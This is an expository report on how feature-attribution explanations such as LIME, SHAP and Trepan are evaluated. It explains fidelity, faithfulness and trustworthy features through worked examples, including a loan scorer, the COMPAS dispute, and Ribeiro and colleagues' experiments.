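# Evaluating feature-attribution explanations: fidelity to the model and trustworthiness of the features

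## What does a feature-attribution explanation claim?

A feature-attribution explanation is a list of numbers meant to measure how much each input to a machine-learning model contributed to a prediction. A bank might use one to find out why its model refused an applicant, and a doctor might use one to see which part of a scan led a model to report a tumour. Researchers in explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to make such models understandable, have proposed dozens of methods for computing these lists. They judge the lists both by whether they describe the model correctly and by whether the inputs at the top are ones that a prediction should depend on.

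A developer gathers past cases, each with some measurements and a known outcome, and a training procedure searches for a function that predicts the outcome from the measurements. These measurements are the model's *features*. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a neural network that uses features such as age and existing illnesses to predict whether patients in critical care will die. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) uses the term *black box* for a function that is too complicated for any human to follow or that its owner keeps secret. In either case, an outsider can feed in an input x and read off the output f(x), and many explanation methods need nothing more.

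For a model with d features, an *attribution* is a row of d numbers, φ₁ to φ_d. A positive number means that the feature pushed the output up, and a negative number means that it pushed the output down. A global attribution gives a feature such as a patient's age one score for the whole model, while a local attribution gives it a separate score for each patient. Most well-known local methods are additive. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) explains that the numbers in an additive attribution should sum to the gap between the model's output for this input and its output for a reference input, such as an average case. An additive attribution is therefore a claim about how much of that gap each feature accounts for.

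Some explanations leave out the attribution values and give only a *rationale*, a subset of the features, often the few with the highest attributions. United States law similarly requires a lender that refuses credit to send the applicant a notice of its principal reasons. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) examines a bank's proposal to choose those reasons by attribution.

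A feature-attribution explanation is a claim only about the model's output. Haufe and colleagues warn that treating a symptom can change a model's prediction without changing the illness.

### How LIME and SHAP produce the numbers

One way to compute an attribution is to build a *surrogate*, a simple model g that imitates f, and take the attribution scores from g. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced the best-known method of this kind, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), whose surrogate imitates f only near one input. LIME first describes that input in parts that a person can recognise, such as words in a text, each present or absent, or patches of similar pixels in a photograph, each visible or grey. It then takes four further steps.

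1. *Perturb the input.* Switch off a random selection of the parts, and repeat this until there are several thousand altered copies.
2. *Query the model.* Run every copy through f and record the output.
3. *Weight the copies by closeness.* A copy at distance D from the original gets the weight exp(−D²/σ²), where σ sets the width of the neighbourhood. With σ = 0.5, a copy at distance 0.1 counts for 0.96 and a copy at distance 1 for only 0.02.
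4. *Fit a sparse linear model.* Choose at most K parts with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, then fit the coefficients of those K parts by weighted least squares. These coefficients are the attribution.

In symbols, LIME looks for the surrogate

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of [ L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g) ],

where G is a family of simple models and πₓ is the closeness weight. The first term is the local loss, L = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))². It adds up the squared differences between model and surrogate over all the copies; z is a copy in the form that the model accepts, and z′ is the same copy as a row of on-off switches. The second term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. For linear surrogates it is zero up to K non-zero coefficients and infinite beyond that. Without it the smallest loss would tend to go to a surrogate with hundreds of coefficients, which no one could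 read.

A linear surrogate will not describe the model well if the model is highly nonlinear even close to x. The parts chosen for the explanation can also be inadequate. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia photographs as retro, which no selection of visible patches could explain. In their experiments, they tested separately whether the surrogates match the model and whether they help people decide when to trust it.

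Another route comes from game theory. In the early 1950s the mathematician Lloyd Shapley devised a rule for dividing the proceeds of a joint venture among its members. Let the members join one at a time, note how much each adds on arrival, and average over every possible order of arrival. In an attribution the features take the place of the members and the model's output takes the place of the proceeds:

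φᵢ = (1/d!) · Σ over all orders of [ v(features before i, together with i) − v(features before i) ],

where v(S) is the model's output when only the features in S are known. Sarpong and Commey work through the smallest interesting case, f = x₁ · x₂ at the input (1, 1), with (0, 0) as the reference. If feature 1 arrives first, the product stays at 0, and feature 2 then lifts it to 1. If feature 2 arrives first, the credits are the other way round. Each feature adds 0 in one order and 1 in the other, so each has a *Shapley value* of ½. Now take (1, 0) as the reference. Feature 1 already has its final value, and all the credit goes to feature 2. Neither answer is a mistake, because they compare the same prediction with different starting points.

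Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, built SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) on this rule. They define v(S) as the model's expected output given only the features in S. They also proved that, once v is fixed, the Shapley values are the only additive attribution that meets three conditions: the attributions add up to the output, an absent feature gets zero, and a feature's attribution doesn't fall if its contribution grows from one model to another. LIME's regression yields the same values if one drops the complexity penalty and replaces the closeness weights with a particular set of other weights. For a linear model with unrelated features, each feature's Shapley value is its coefficient times its difference from the average, wᵢ · (xᵢ − mean of xᵢ).

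### A loan scorer and four explanations

Suppose that a lender scores the risk of default with the model

f = 0.6 × debt + 0.4 × postcode.

Debt runs from 0 to 1. Postcode is 1 for districts where many earlier borrowers defaulted and 0 for the rest. The lender also knows each applicant's income band, 1 for low and 0 for high, but the model does not use it. Income band and postcode have the same value for 95% of applicants, and all three features average 0.5. An applicant with a debt of 0.8 and a postcode of 1 scores 0.88, which is 0.38 above the average of 0.50. The linear formula attributes 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18 of this difference to debt and 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.20 to postcode.

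Explanation A lists debt and postcode, with the model's own coefficients. It is exact, and it includes a feature that many people would object to, since postcode can stand in for ethnicity. Explanation B lists debt and income band, and its surrogate is g = 0.6 × debt + 0.4 × income band. The scores from g and f are identical for 95% of applicants and differ by 0.4 for the other 5%, so the average error is 0.02, and the two agree on at least 95% of decisions at any cut-off. Income is also a respectable factor for a lender to consider. But B is wrong about what the model uses, because the model relies on postcode rather than income band.

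*Fidelity* is how closely a surrogate's outputs match the model's. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (Subhash, Chen et al., 2022) expresses it as a loss between the model's prediction and the explanation's, summed over a set of inputs. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes the way the model depends on its inputs. B has high fidelity but poor faithfulness. If the postcode changes from 0 to 1 and income band stays the same, f rises by 0.4 but g doesn't change. An applicant who believes B and moves into the higher income band won't improve her result.

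Terminology in the literature is inconsistent. Shanklin and colleagues treat fidelity and faithfulness as synonyms, and Subhash and colleagues found papers that use the same word for different quantities or different words for the same quantity. Separating fidelity from faithfulness is useful in practice because a surrogate produces outputs that researchers can compare with the model's, whereas a list of attributions does not. To check a list, they usually change the inputs and observe how the model responds. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes measuring faithfulness as an open problem, because nobody observes a model's decision process directly and each test relies on a different proxy for it.

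Explanation C is for a different lender's model, 0.6 × debt + 0.4 × missed payments, and lists exactly those two features. Explanation D is for the first lender's model, but it replaces postcode with whether the applicant's surname falls in the first half of the alphabet. This is true of half the applicants and is unrelated to where they live.

| Explanation | Features listed | Average error | Describes what the model uses? | Features acceptable for lending? |
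|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | debt, postcode | 0 | yes | postcode is not |
| B | debt, income band | 0.02 | no | yes |
| C (other lender) | debt, missed payments | 0 | yes | yes |
| D | debt, surname initial | 0.20 | no | surname initial is not |

Only C passes both tests, which is possible because it explains a different model. Any accurate explanation of the first lender's model must include postcode. The objection to A is therefore an objection to the model, and A is the only one of the three explanations of that model that would let a regulator raise it.

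Rudin describes a real dispute with the same structure, in which the surrogate may have shown an objectionable feature that the model did not use. COMPAS is a proprietary tool that American courts use in bail and parole decisions, and it predicts whether a person will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear surrogate to its scores, found that the surrogate depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. Rudin replies that age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data. A surrogate could therefore reproduce the scores well by using race even if COMPAS never does, so a close fit doesn't establish whether COMPAS uses race.

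An explanation like B may do more harm than an obviously bad one. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) imagine a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with a convincing explanation and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. They argue that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) also suggests that one cannot infer good behaviour from good-looking explanations. In its controlled tests of training methods that use explanations to steer image models away from shortcuts, more sensible-looking explanations did not mean that the model relied less on the shortcut, nor did better behaviour bring more sensible-looking explanations.

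Shapley values do not avoid the problem of the stand-in feature, because they depend on how the method fills in unknown features. When income band is added to the features being scored, it gets exactly zero if the method fills in unknown features at random from the whole population. If the method instead infers them from the known features, income band gets credit for revealing the postcode. For the applicant above, if debt is unrelated to the other two features and her income band is also 1, this second method splits postcode's original 0.20 into 0.11 for postcode and 0.09 for income band.

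Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, found this effect in a model that predicts death within five years from health-survey data. Body mass index received credit under the inferring version even though they had trained the model without it. They consider neither version wrong. An applicant who wants to know what the bank's model responds to needs the first version, while a biologist searching for genes related to a disease may prefer the inferring version, since she cares little about the particular model. This seems right for the loan scorer, but a reader who sees only "income band: 0.09" cannot tell which version produced it.

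### Three standards for a trustworthy feature

The last column of the table depends on a judgement that querying the model cannot provide. A *trustworthy feature* is one that a prediction should be based on, according to some stated standard, and at least three such standards are in use.

In the most familiar sense, a feature is trustworthy if its use is acceptable to experts or under the law. In an example from Haufe and colleagues, a radiologist would probably trust a cancer diagnosis more if she learned that the model relied on the patch of tissue she considers cancerous. A lawyer might instead check that the model does not rely on race or sex.

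A weaker, statistical standard requires only that the feature be related to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues formalize this as the statistical association property, which an attribution method has if a non-zero score for feature xⱼ always implies that xⱼ and the outcome y are statistically dependent. Many popular methods lack this property. Suppose that a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, while normal blood pressure shifts with age. A good model will correct the reading for the patient's age. Age then improves the prediction and may get a sizeable attribution, although age alone is unrelated to the disease. Statisticians call such a feature a *suppressor variable*. A doctor could well find such a feature acceptable.

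A further requirement is that a feature still predicts the label in new data. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) describes a model that detected pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospitals. It had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place on the patient, whose position varied between hospitals. The token was correlated with the disease in the training data but would not be at a hospital with different practices, which makes it a *spurious feature*. However, a stable feature is not necessarily a cause. Tides and the brightness of the night both depend on the moon, so each keeps predicting the other without causing it.

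Researchers seldom say which standard they are using. Bell and Wang read 287 papers on spurious correlations and classified the reasons given for objecting to such correlations, allowing more than one reason per paper. They found that 44% of the papers cited failure to generalise to new data, 36% irrelevance to the task, 28% social or ethical harm, and 18% a difference from human reasoning. Only 4% used the causal definition that would appear in a statistics textbook.

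The lender's postcode feature can meet one standard and fail another. It is related to default because the lender coded the districts by their record of defaults. It may be stable for some years and then stop predicting default as a district changes. A regulator could also forbid its use from the start, however well it predicts.

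## How did the LIME study test both fidelity and trust?

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME in six experiments. Three were simulations in which a fixed rule replaced the reader, and three used human participants.

The computer experiments used 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews, with 1,600 of each for training and 400 for testing. The models classified each review as positive or negative from its words. The experiments compared LIME with three other explainers, and all four could name at most ten words per review.

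- *Parzen* builds a smooth imitation of the whole model and picks the words to which that imitation responds most steeply.
- *Greedy* deletes the word that contributes most to the predicted class, then the next, until the prediction changes or ten words have gone.
- *Random* picks ten words by chance.

### Recovering the words a model uses

To check whether an explanation includes the features that a model really uses, the researchers worked with models whose workings they knew. They trained a sparse logistic regression, which adds up a weight for each word, and a decision tree, which applies a series of yes-or-no tests about words. Neither could use more than ten words for any one review. The words a model used form the gold set, and an explanation's score is its *recall*, the share of the gold set that it includes. If a model relies on "superb" and "dull" and the explanation lists only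 "superb", recall is 50%.

LIME's average recall was above 90% for both models on both sets of reviews. Parzen scored low, probably because a model with so many features is hard to approximate across all inputs. Greedy did about as well as Parzen on logistic regression but much worse on decision trees, where deleting a single word often leaves the prediction unchanged.

Ribeiro and colleagues use "faithful" both for this recall result and for a small gap between the surrogate's outputs and the model's. For Explanation B of the loan scorer, that gap is small, but recall would be only 50% because B includes debt but omits postcode. In this report's terms, the recall test therefore measures faithfulness, although LIME selects its surrogate for fidelity.

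A recall of 90% is also easier to achieve than it sounds. Maas (2020), in *How do you explain that?*, reran the experiment with the published code, *lime experiments*, and counted the gold words. On average, the logistic regression used only two or three per review and the tree about 1.5, but every explanation could name ten words, so it could include seven irrelevant ones and still score 100%. When Maas let the logistic regression use more words, between seven and ten on average, recall fell for every explainer.

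Recall also doesn't depend on the order of the words. Maas added a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when an explainer puts the most important words first. On the loosened logistic regression, LIME scored below 0.8 and SHAP scored 0.9 or more. On decision trees, LIME scored higher than SHAP, but no explainer scored above 0.73.

Theory gives some reason to expect LIME to do well on models this simple. *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (2020) proves that, for simple trees built on the presence of words, LIME gives large weights to the words in the tree and small weights to the rest. *Explaining the Explainer* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) shows that, for linear models, LIME's coefficients are proportional to the model's own slopes, though badly chosen settings can make it miss important features.

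*Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) tested the sizes of the weights by comparing explanations with the true scores in two readable models, logistic regression and naive Bayes. LIME's scores were the closest to the true ones by two distance measures, but a rival method often ranked the features more accurately. All these tests need a model whose features are known, and such models least need an explainer. Good results are encouraging for black boxes, but they don't establish how LIME behaves on them.

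### A simulated user with a list of bad words

To test trust, Ribeiro and colleagues randomly selected 25% of the features and labeled them untrustworthy. These features represented things that a knowledgeable user would want a model to ignore, such as email headers. The researchers then made two judgments about each test prediction.

1. *The oracle.* Delete every untrustworthy word from the review and run the model again. If the predicted class changes, the prediction is untrustworthy. Otherwise it is trustworthy.
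2. *The simulated user.* Start from the surrogate's prediction and subtract the weights of any untrustworthy words in the explanation. If the surrogate's predicted class changes, the user distrusts the prediction.

Suppose that a model gives a review a 0.70 probability of being positive. LIME's surrogate starts at 0.30, adds 0.15 for "superb" and 0.30 for "gift", and subtracts 0.05 for "dull", for the same total of 0.70. Two words in the review, "gift" and "Tuesday", were drawn at random as untrustworthy. The user subtracts 0.30 for "gift", gets 0.40, which is below the cut-off of 0.5, and distrusts the prediction. The oracle deletes both words and runs the model again. If the model now returns 0.44, the oracle also distrusts the prediction. If it returns 0.55, perhaps because "superb" has more influence when "gift" is absent, the user has rejected a prediction that the oracle accepts.

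The final score has to count both wrongly trusted and wrongly distrusted predictions. *Precision* is the share of the predictions trusted by the user that the oracle also calls trustworthy. Recall, in this test, is the share of the trustworthy predictions that the user trusts. The *F1 score* is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall),

and it is low if either of them is low. Say that 300 of 400 predictions are trustworthy, and that the user trusts 290, of which 280 are among the 300. Precision is 280/290 = 0.966, recall is 280/300 = 0.933, and F1 is 0.949.

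The table gives the F1 scores, multiplied by 100 and averaged over 100 runs. The random forest, which combines the votes of 1,000 decision trees, used numerical summaries of word meanings that people cannot interpret. Ribeiro and colleagues found similar results for reviews of electronics and kitchen goods.

| Reviews | Model explained | Random | Greedy | Parzen | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
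| Books | Logistic regression | 14.6 | 53.7 | 84.0 | 96.6 |
| Books | Nearest neighbours | 14.8 | 47.4 | 87.6 | 94.5 |
| Books | Random forest | 14.7 | 45.0 | 94.3 | 96.2 |
| Books | Support vector machine | 14.7 | 53.3 | 92.3 | 96.7 |
| DVDs | Logistic regression | 14.2 | 52.4 | 87.0 | 96.6 |
| DVDs | Nearest neighbours | 14.3 | 58.1 | 81.7 | 91.8 |
| DVDs | Random forest | 14.5 | 46.6 | 94.2 | 96.1 |
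| DVDs | Support vector machine | 14.4 | 55.1 | 87.3 | 95.6 |

LIME has the highest score in every row, but its lead over random and greedy isn't very informative. They give no weights, so their simulated user follows a stricter rule and distrusts a prediction if any word in the explanation is untrustworthy. Ten random words have about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of including no untrustworthy word, so this user rejects roughly 94% of predictions, both good and bad. Even with perfect precision, the F1 score would be about 11, not far from the 14 or 15 in the table.

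Parzen is a fairer comparison for LIME because both are tested with the same kind of simulated user. On random forests, its score is within two points of LIME's. The study doesn't report the score of a user who trusts every prediction, which would be a useful baseline. If the oracle accepts 75% of predictions, such a user would get an F1 of 86 without reading any explanation. If it accepts 90%, the F1 would be 95.

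Maas also found that the original test misses cases where the surrogate and the model predict different classes before any word is removed, because it checks only whether each prediction changes. Maas therefore multiplied F1 by the share of predictions on which the two initially agree. LIME still scored about 96 on logistic regression for books and DVDs, but only 84 and 80 on nearest neighbours. Parzen's scores ranged from 35 to 68 across three sets of reviews. SHAP, whose attributions add up to the model's output by construction, did best on every type of model except decision trees, where LIME led.

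### What the trust score measures

These scores don't depend on whether a word deserves trust. The draw may mark "superb" as untrustworthy and leave "Tuesday" unmarked. The oracle records only how the model responds when some words are deleted. It uses no expert judgment or law, and it doesn't check whether the review was in fact positive, so a wrong prediction can count as trustworthy. The trust test is thus a *perturbation test*, which changes features and compares the model's response with what the explanation implies.

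The loan scorer shows how closely this trust depends on faithfulness. Suppose the lender refuses anyone who scores above 0.5 and a regulator has listed postcode as untrustworthy. Setting postcode to 0 lowers the applicant's score from 0.88 to 0.48, which reverses the refusal, so the oracle labels the prediction untrustworthy. A user with Explanation A subtracts 0.40 for postcode and reaches the same verdict. A user with Explanation B finds no listed feature to subtract and trusts the refusal. The procedure works the same way whether or not the list is sensible. If the regulator had listed debt instead, the oracle would again label the prediction untrustworthy, because postcode alone gives only 0.40.

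The high scores do support the narrower conclusion that someone who already knows which features are bad can use LIME's weights to find many of the predictions that depend on them. This is valuable to a regulator with a list of forbidden features, but less helpful to the doctor in the study's opening illustration. She sees that a model predicted flu because of sneezing and headache, despite the absence of fatigue, and must decide from medical knowledge whether those are good reasons. Her knowledge may not be enough, since one of the symptoms could be a suppressor variable.

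A simulated user also never overlooks a bad word or gets the subtraction wrong. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022) describes a later design for checking simulated users against people. The researchers gave the same kinds of explanation to an algorithmic agent and to human participants, 20 for each kind, and tested whether the agent did well with the explanations that helped the people.

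### Choosing between two models

In the remaining computer experiment, the standard for trust comes from outside the model. Ribeiro and colleagues added ten artificial words to the reviews. In the training and validation data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in one class and 20% in the other. If the classes are equally large, a review containing such a word has a two-in-three chance of belonging to the class where the word is more common. In the test data, each word appeared in 10% of the reviews in both classes, so it did not help predict the class.

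The researchers then trained pairs of random forests until they found a pair whose validation accuracy differed by no more than 0.1 percentage points but whose test accuracy differed by at least 5. A developer with only the validation data could not tell which forest was better. The simulated user looked at a few explanations from each forest and marked any planted words in them as untrustworthy. It then estimated how many of each forest's validation predictions depended on the marked words and chose the forest with fewer such predictions.

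People have time for only a few explanations, so the study introduced *submodular pick*, a procedure for choosing a small set of reviews whose explanations cover many important words without repeating each other. A word's importance is the square root of the sum of its absolute weights over all explanations. The procedure repeatedly adds the review whose explanation covers the most additional importance, which guarantees at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best possible coverage.

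Across 800 runs, the user chose the better forest more often with LIME than with greedy. Submodular pick worked better than choosing reviews at random, especially when the user saw only a few. Parzen did only slightly better than chance, although its F1 on random forests in the trust test was 94. The two experiments used different forests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a high F1 does not guarantee explanations that expose a bad model.

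The planted words are spurious features in the strict sense, and test accuracy determines which choice was right. However, the simulated user recognises every planted word, an assumption that later experiments with planted features relaxed.

### What people did with the explanations

For two of the human studies, Ribeiro and colleagues used posts from online discussion groups about Christianity and atheism. A classifier trained on the raw posts had learned from clues such as the word "Posting" in the headers, which occurred in 22% of the training posts, 99% of them from the atheism group. The researchers trained a second classifier after removing many such clues. They also collected 819 web pages on each topic to test both classifiers on text from outside the discussion groups.

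| Training data | Accuracy on the original test posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Raw posts | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned posts | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Anyone who chose by test accuracy would pick the worse classifier. The researchers recruited crowd workers who knew something about religion but were not machine learning experts. Each saw six documents, with up to six words highlighted for each classifier, and said which classifier would do better in the real world. Each combination of explainer and document selection method had 100 participants, most of whom chose correctly. Participants did better with LIME than with the greedy explainer, and better with submodular pick than with randomly chosen documents. Grassal (2018) reports in a student seminar report, *Interpreting Machine Learning Models via Local Linear Approximations*, that about 90% chose correctly with the best combination.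 No group worked without explanations, so the study can't show how much the explanations helped.

Most participants told Ribeiro and colleagues that they chose the classifier with the more meaningful words. González, Rogers and Søgaard (2021), in *On the Interaction of Belief Bias and Explanations*, object that this makes the task too easy. Participants can readily see which classifier matches what people believe about religious writing, so they can choose mostly from prior belief.

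González and colleagues asked participants to predict a reading-comprehension model's answers with the help of highlighted words. For an accurate model, participants predicted 84% of answers correctly with highlights from a method called integrated gradients and 79% with those from plain gradients. The order reversed for a model trained to pick out the first place in the passage where the question's last word occurs, a rule that no reader would expect. For that model, participants predicted 69% correctly with plain gradients, 58% with integrated gradients, and 16% without highlights. Explanations therefore helped even where participants' beliefs could not, but a test with only the accurate model would have favored integrated gradients, the less helpful method for the second model.

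Choosing between models is harder when the worse one is less obviously bad. *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification* (Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, 2019) compared a well-trained review classifier (F1 score 0.90) with one whose training was stopped early (0.81). The study used only reviews that both models put in the same class, so participants could not use the predictions to tell the models apart. Participants could answer that they had no preference, and a confident wrong choice lowered the explanation method's score more than a hesitant one.

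The second study by Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to repair the classifier trained on raw posts. Ten workers each looked at ten posts, with ten highlighted words per post, and marked the words the classifier should not use. The researchers retrained the classifier once for each worker, leaving out the words that worker had marked, and showed each of the ten new classifiers to five more workers. After a third round they had 250 classifiers. Average accuracy on the web pages rose, although the workers did not know the pages existed. Each path through the three rounds took about 11 minutes of work and removed an average of 200 words with submodular pick, compared with 157 with random choice.

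This is the best evidence in the paper that explanations can lead people to trustworthy features, because accuracy on new data doesn't depend on the explainer or the worker's opinion. LIME showed the workers which words to judge, and they judged them using their own ordinary knowledge of which words relate to religion.

In the best-known experiment, the researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier. They chose 20 training photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal's appearance. The researchers then showed ten predictions to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students said whether they would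 trust the classifier in the real world and how they thought it distinguished wolves from huskies, then answered again after seeing LIME's explanations for the same photographs.

The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3. The number who mentioned snow or the background as a possible clue rose from 12 to 25, as judged by a majority of three independent readers. The second result is more convincing. A fall in trust is the right response to this classifier, but the study included no good classifier, and the students might have become suspicious of that one too. The study also had no group that looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, and 12 students had already noticed the snow from the two mistakes.

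Later researchers reused the husky and wolf task with a measure on which people cannot score better just by becoming more suspicious. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (2021), a set of experiments with 1,150 participants, people studied explanations and then predicted the classifier's answers. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports that every attribution method tested made those predictions more accurate on huskies and wolves.

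## How closely does an explanation reproduce the model's outputs?

Researchers measured fidelity long before LIME. *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* (Craven and Shavlik, 1995) introduced Trepan, a program that turns a trained neural network into a decision tree. Trepan uses only the network's inputs and outputs. It submits cases to the network, records the predicted classes, and grows a tree that matches those predictions as often as possible.

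Trepan starts the tree as a single node. It scores each node by multiplying the share of cases that reach it by the share of those cases on which the tree and the network disagree, then splits the node with the highest score. A node that 10% of cases reach, with 50% disagreement, scores 0.05 and is split before a node that 40% reach, with 10% disagreement, which scores 0.04. Few training cases reach the lower nodes, so Trepan generates more by drawing each feature's value from its distribution in the training data, and the network labels them. In the experiments, Trepan used at least 1,000 cases for each split and stopped at 15 splits.

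Craven and Shavlik defined fidelity as the share of test cases on which the tree and the network choose the same class. For n test cases,

fidelity = (1/n) · Σ 1[g(xᵢ) = f(xᵢ)],

where 1[…] is 1 if the two classes match and 0 if they don't. Accuracy has the same form, with the true class in place of f(xᵢ).

| Task | Network's accuracy | Accuracy of a tree trained on the data | Accuracy of Trepan's tree | Fidelity of Trepan's tree |
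|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% |
| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% |

On the promoter task, which is to recognise the stretches of DNA where the copying of a gene begins, Trepan's tree was right more often than it agreed with the network. The two disagreed on 14.3% of sequences, and the network was 3 points more accurate. Because a sequence either is a promoter or isn't, exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree. The network must therefore have been right and the tree wrong on about 8.65% of all sequences, and the reverse on about 5.65%. The network misclassified 9.4% of sequences, so the tree reproduced only about 40% of its mistakes. A developer who wanted to know why the network fails would learn little from this tree,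 despite its overall fidelity of 86%.

*NN2Rules* (2022), which extracts rule lists from neural networks, deals with this by also reporting fidelity on only the test cases that the network gets wrong. The agreement rate is also easy to inflate when one class is rare. If a model refuses 5% of applicants, a surrogate that accepts everyone has a fidelity of 95%.

Craven (1996), in *Extracting Comprehensible Models from Trained Neural Networks*, extended Trepan to networks that predict numbers. Two numbers rarely match exactly, so for such models researchers usually compare the surrogate's errors with the spread of the model's outputs:

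R² = 1 − Σ (f(xᵢ) − g(xᵢ))² / Σ (f(xᵢ) − f̄)²,

where f̄ is the model's average output. An R² of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is what a surrogate would get by always giving the average. A surrogate that does worse than that has a negative R².

If all debts from 0 to 1 are equally common in both kinds of district, the output of the loan scorer, f = 0.6 × debt + 0.4 × postcode, has a variance of 0.07. Explanation B, which uses income band in place of postcode, is off by 0.4 for 5% of applicants, so its mean squared error is 0.008 and its R² is 0.89. Explanation D, which uses the surname initial instead, has a mean squared error of 0.08 and an R² of −0.14.

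D scores poorly, as it should, but B scores well. If income band and postcode had the same value for every applicant, the surrogate could put the weight of 0.4 on either one or split it between them in any proportion, and R² would be exactly 1 in every case. A high R² shows that the surrogate's outputs can replace the model's on cases like those in the test. It doesn't show which features the model's outputs depend on when several sets of features would produce the same outputs.

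### The choice of neighbourhood

A LIME surrogate only has to match the model near one input, so researchers score it on altered copies of that input. Putting the closeness weights πₓ into both sums gives a local version of R²:

R²ₓ = 1 − Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² / Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − f̄ₓ)²,

where f̄ₓ is the weighted average of the model's outputs. Practice varies. Bouyahia and Kalogeratos (2026), in *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees*, use the weights to fit the surrogate and then score it with an unweighted R² over the copies. With or without weights, the result depends on how far from the input the copies lie.

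Suppose a lender's risk score is 0.2 for debts up to 0.4, rises linearly to 0.8 at a debt of 0.6, and stays there. An applicant has a debt of 0.5 and so a score of 0.5. Two surrogates are straight lines through this point, with slopes of 3 and 1. The table gives their unweighted R² on five copies of the applicant with evenly spaced debts.

| Surrogate | Debts from 0.4 to 0.6 | Debts from 0 to 1 |
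|---|---|---|
| Slope 3 | 1.00 | −8.1 |
| Slope 1 | 0.56 | 0.76 |

The steep line shows how a small repayment would change the applicant's score, and the shallow line fairly summarises how the score varies across all borrowers. We can't use fidelity to decide which explanation is better, because the choice of neighbourhood determines which line has higher fidelity.

*To trust or not to trust an explanation* reports a similar conflict between LIME and SHAP. A random forest gave one person a 0.72 probability of being a frequent caffeine user, and each explanation kept the four most important of ten features. On altered copies of the person's data, generated by LIME's sampling method, LIME's surrogate had a fidelity of 0.762 (measured by F1) and SHAP's only 0.375. SHAP was closer at the person's actual data point, where its four features gave 0.67, which is 0.05 below the model's output, while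 LIME's surrogate was off by about 0.22 on average. According to the study, the first comparison may be biased towards LIME, since LIME chooses its surrogate by minimising the error on such copies.

Rawal, Fu and colleagues (2025) generalise this caution in *Evaluating Model Explanations without Ground Truth*. Once the neighbourhood and the measure of error are fixed, the explainer that scores best is by definition the one that minimises that error in that neighbourhood. With squared error and normally distributed copies of the input, that explainer is LIME. As the copies get closer to the input, the best explanation becomes the gradient, the slope of the model's output in each feature. If the copies instead replace some of the input's values with averages, with suitable weights, the best explainer is SHAP. A local fidelity score can therefore show how well LIME minimises the error it is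 designed to minimise, but it isn't a neutral way to compare LIME with SHAP.

### Turning attributions into predictors

Feature attributions have no outputs of their own to compare with the model's. SHAP values are constructed to add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, so checking the sum doesn't show whether SHAP divides that difference correctly among the features.

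Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, point out that a test of how well an explanation reproduces the model's outputs can easily go wrong. For example, a test might predict a new case by averaging the attribution sums of nearby cases. Each sum is the model's output minus a constant, so the test only averages the model's own outputs, and made-up attributions with the same totals would get the same score.

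Their alternative is to read off each feature's effect separately and add up the effects. The simplest case is the *partial dependence plot*, which shows how the average output changes with one feature. To draw the plot for debt, set every applicant's debt to 0.1, leave the other features alone, and average the model's outputs. Then do the same for 0.2, 0.3 and so on. Subtracting the overall average gives a curve cⱼ for each feature j, and the predictor is

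g(x) = average output + c₁(x₁) + … + c_d(x_d).

For the loan scorer, the curves are 0.6 × (debt − 0.5) and 0.4 × (postcode − 0.5), and the curve for income band is flat. Adding the curves to f's average of 0.5 gives f exactly, so R² is 1.

SHAP and LIME don't produce curves, so Selbæk and Hammer construct them.

1. *Explain a sample of training cases.* Each case gets one attribution per feature. LIME gives slopes, so multiply each slope by the distance between the feature's value and its average.
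2. *Group the cases.* For each feature, sort the cases by its value and divide them into 20 groups of equal size.
3. *Average within each group.* The average value and the average attribution give one point on the curve.
4. *Join the points.* Straight lines between them make a curve that one can read at any value, including values from new cases.

They then add up the curves as before, with no fitted weights, and compute R² against the model's outputs on a quarter of the data held out from the explainer. A flexible learning program given the same curves could raise R² by discovering patterns that the explanation never contained.

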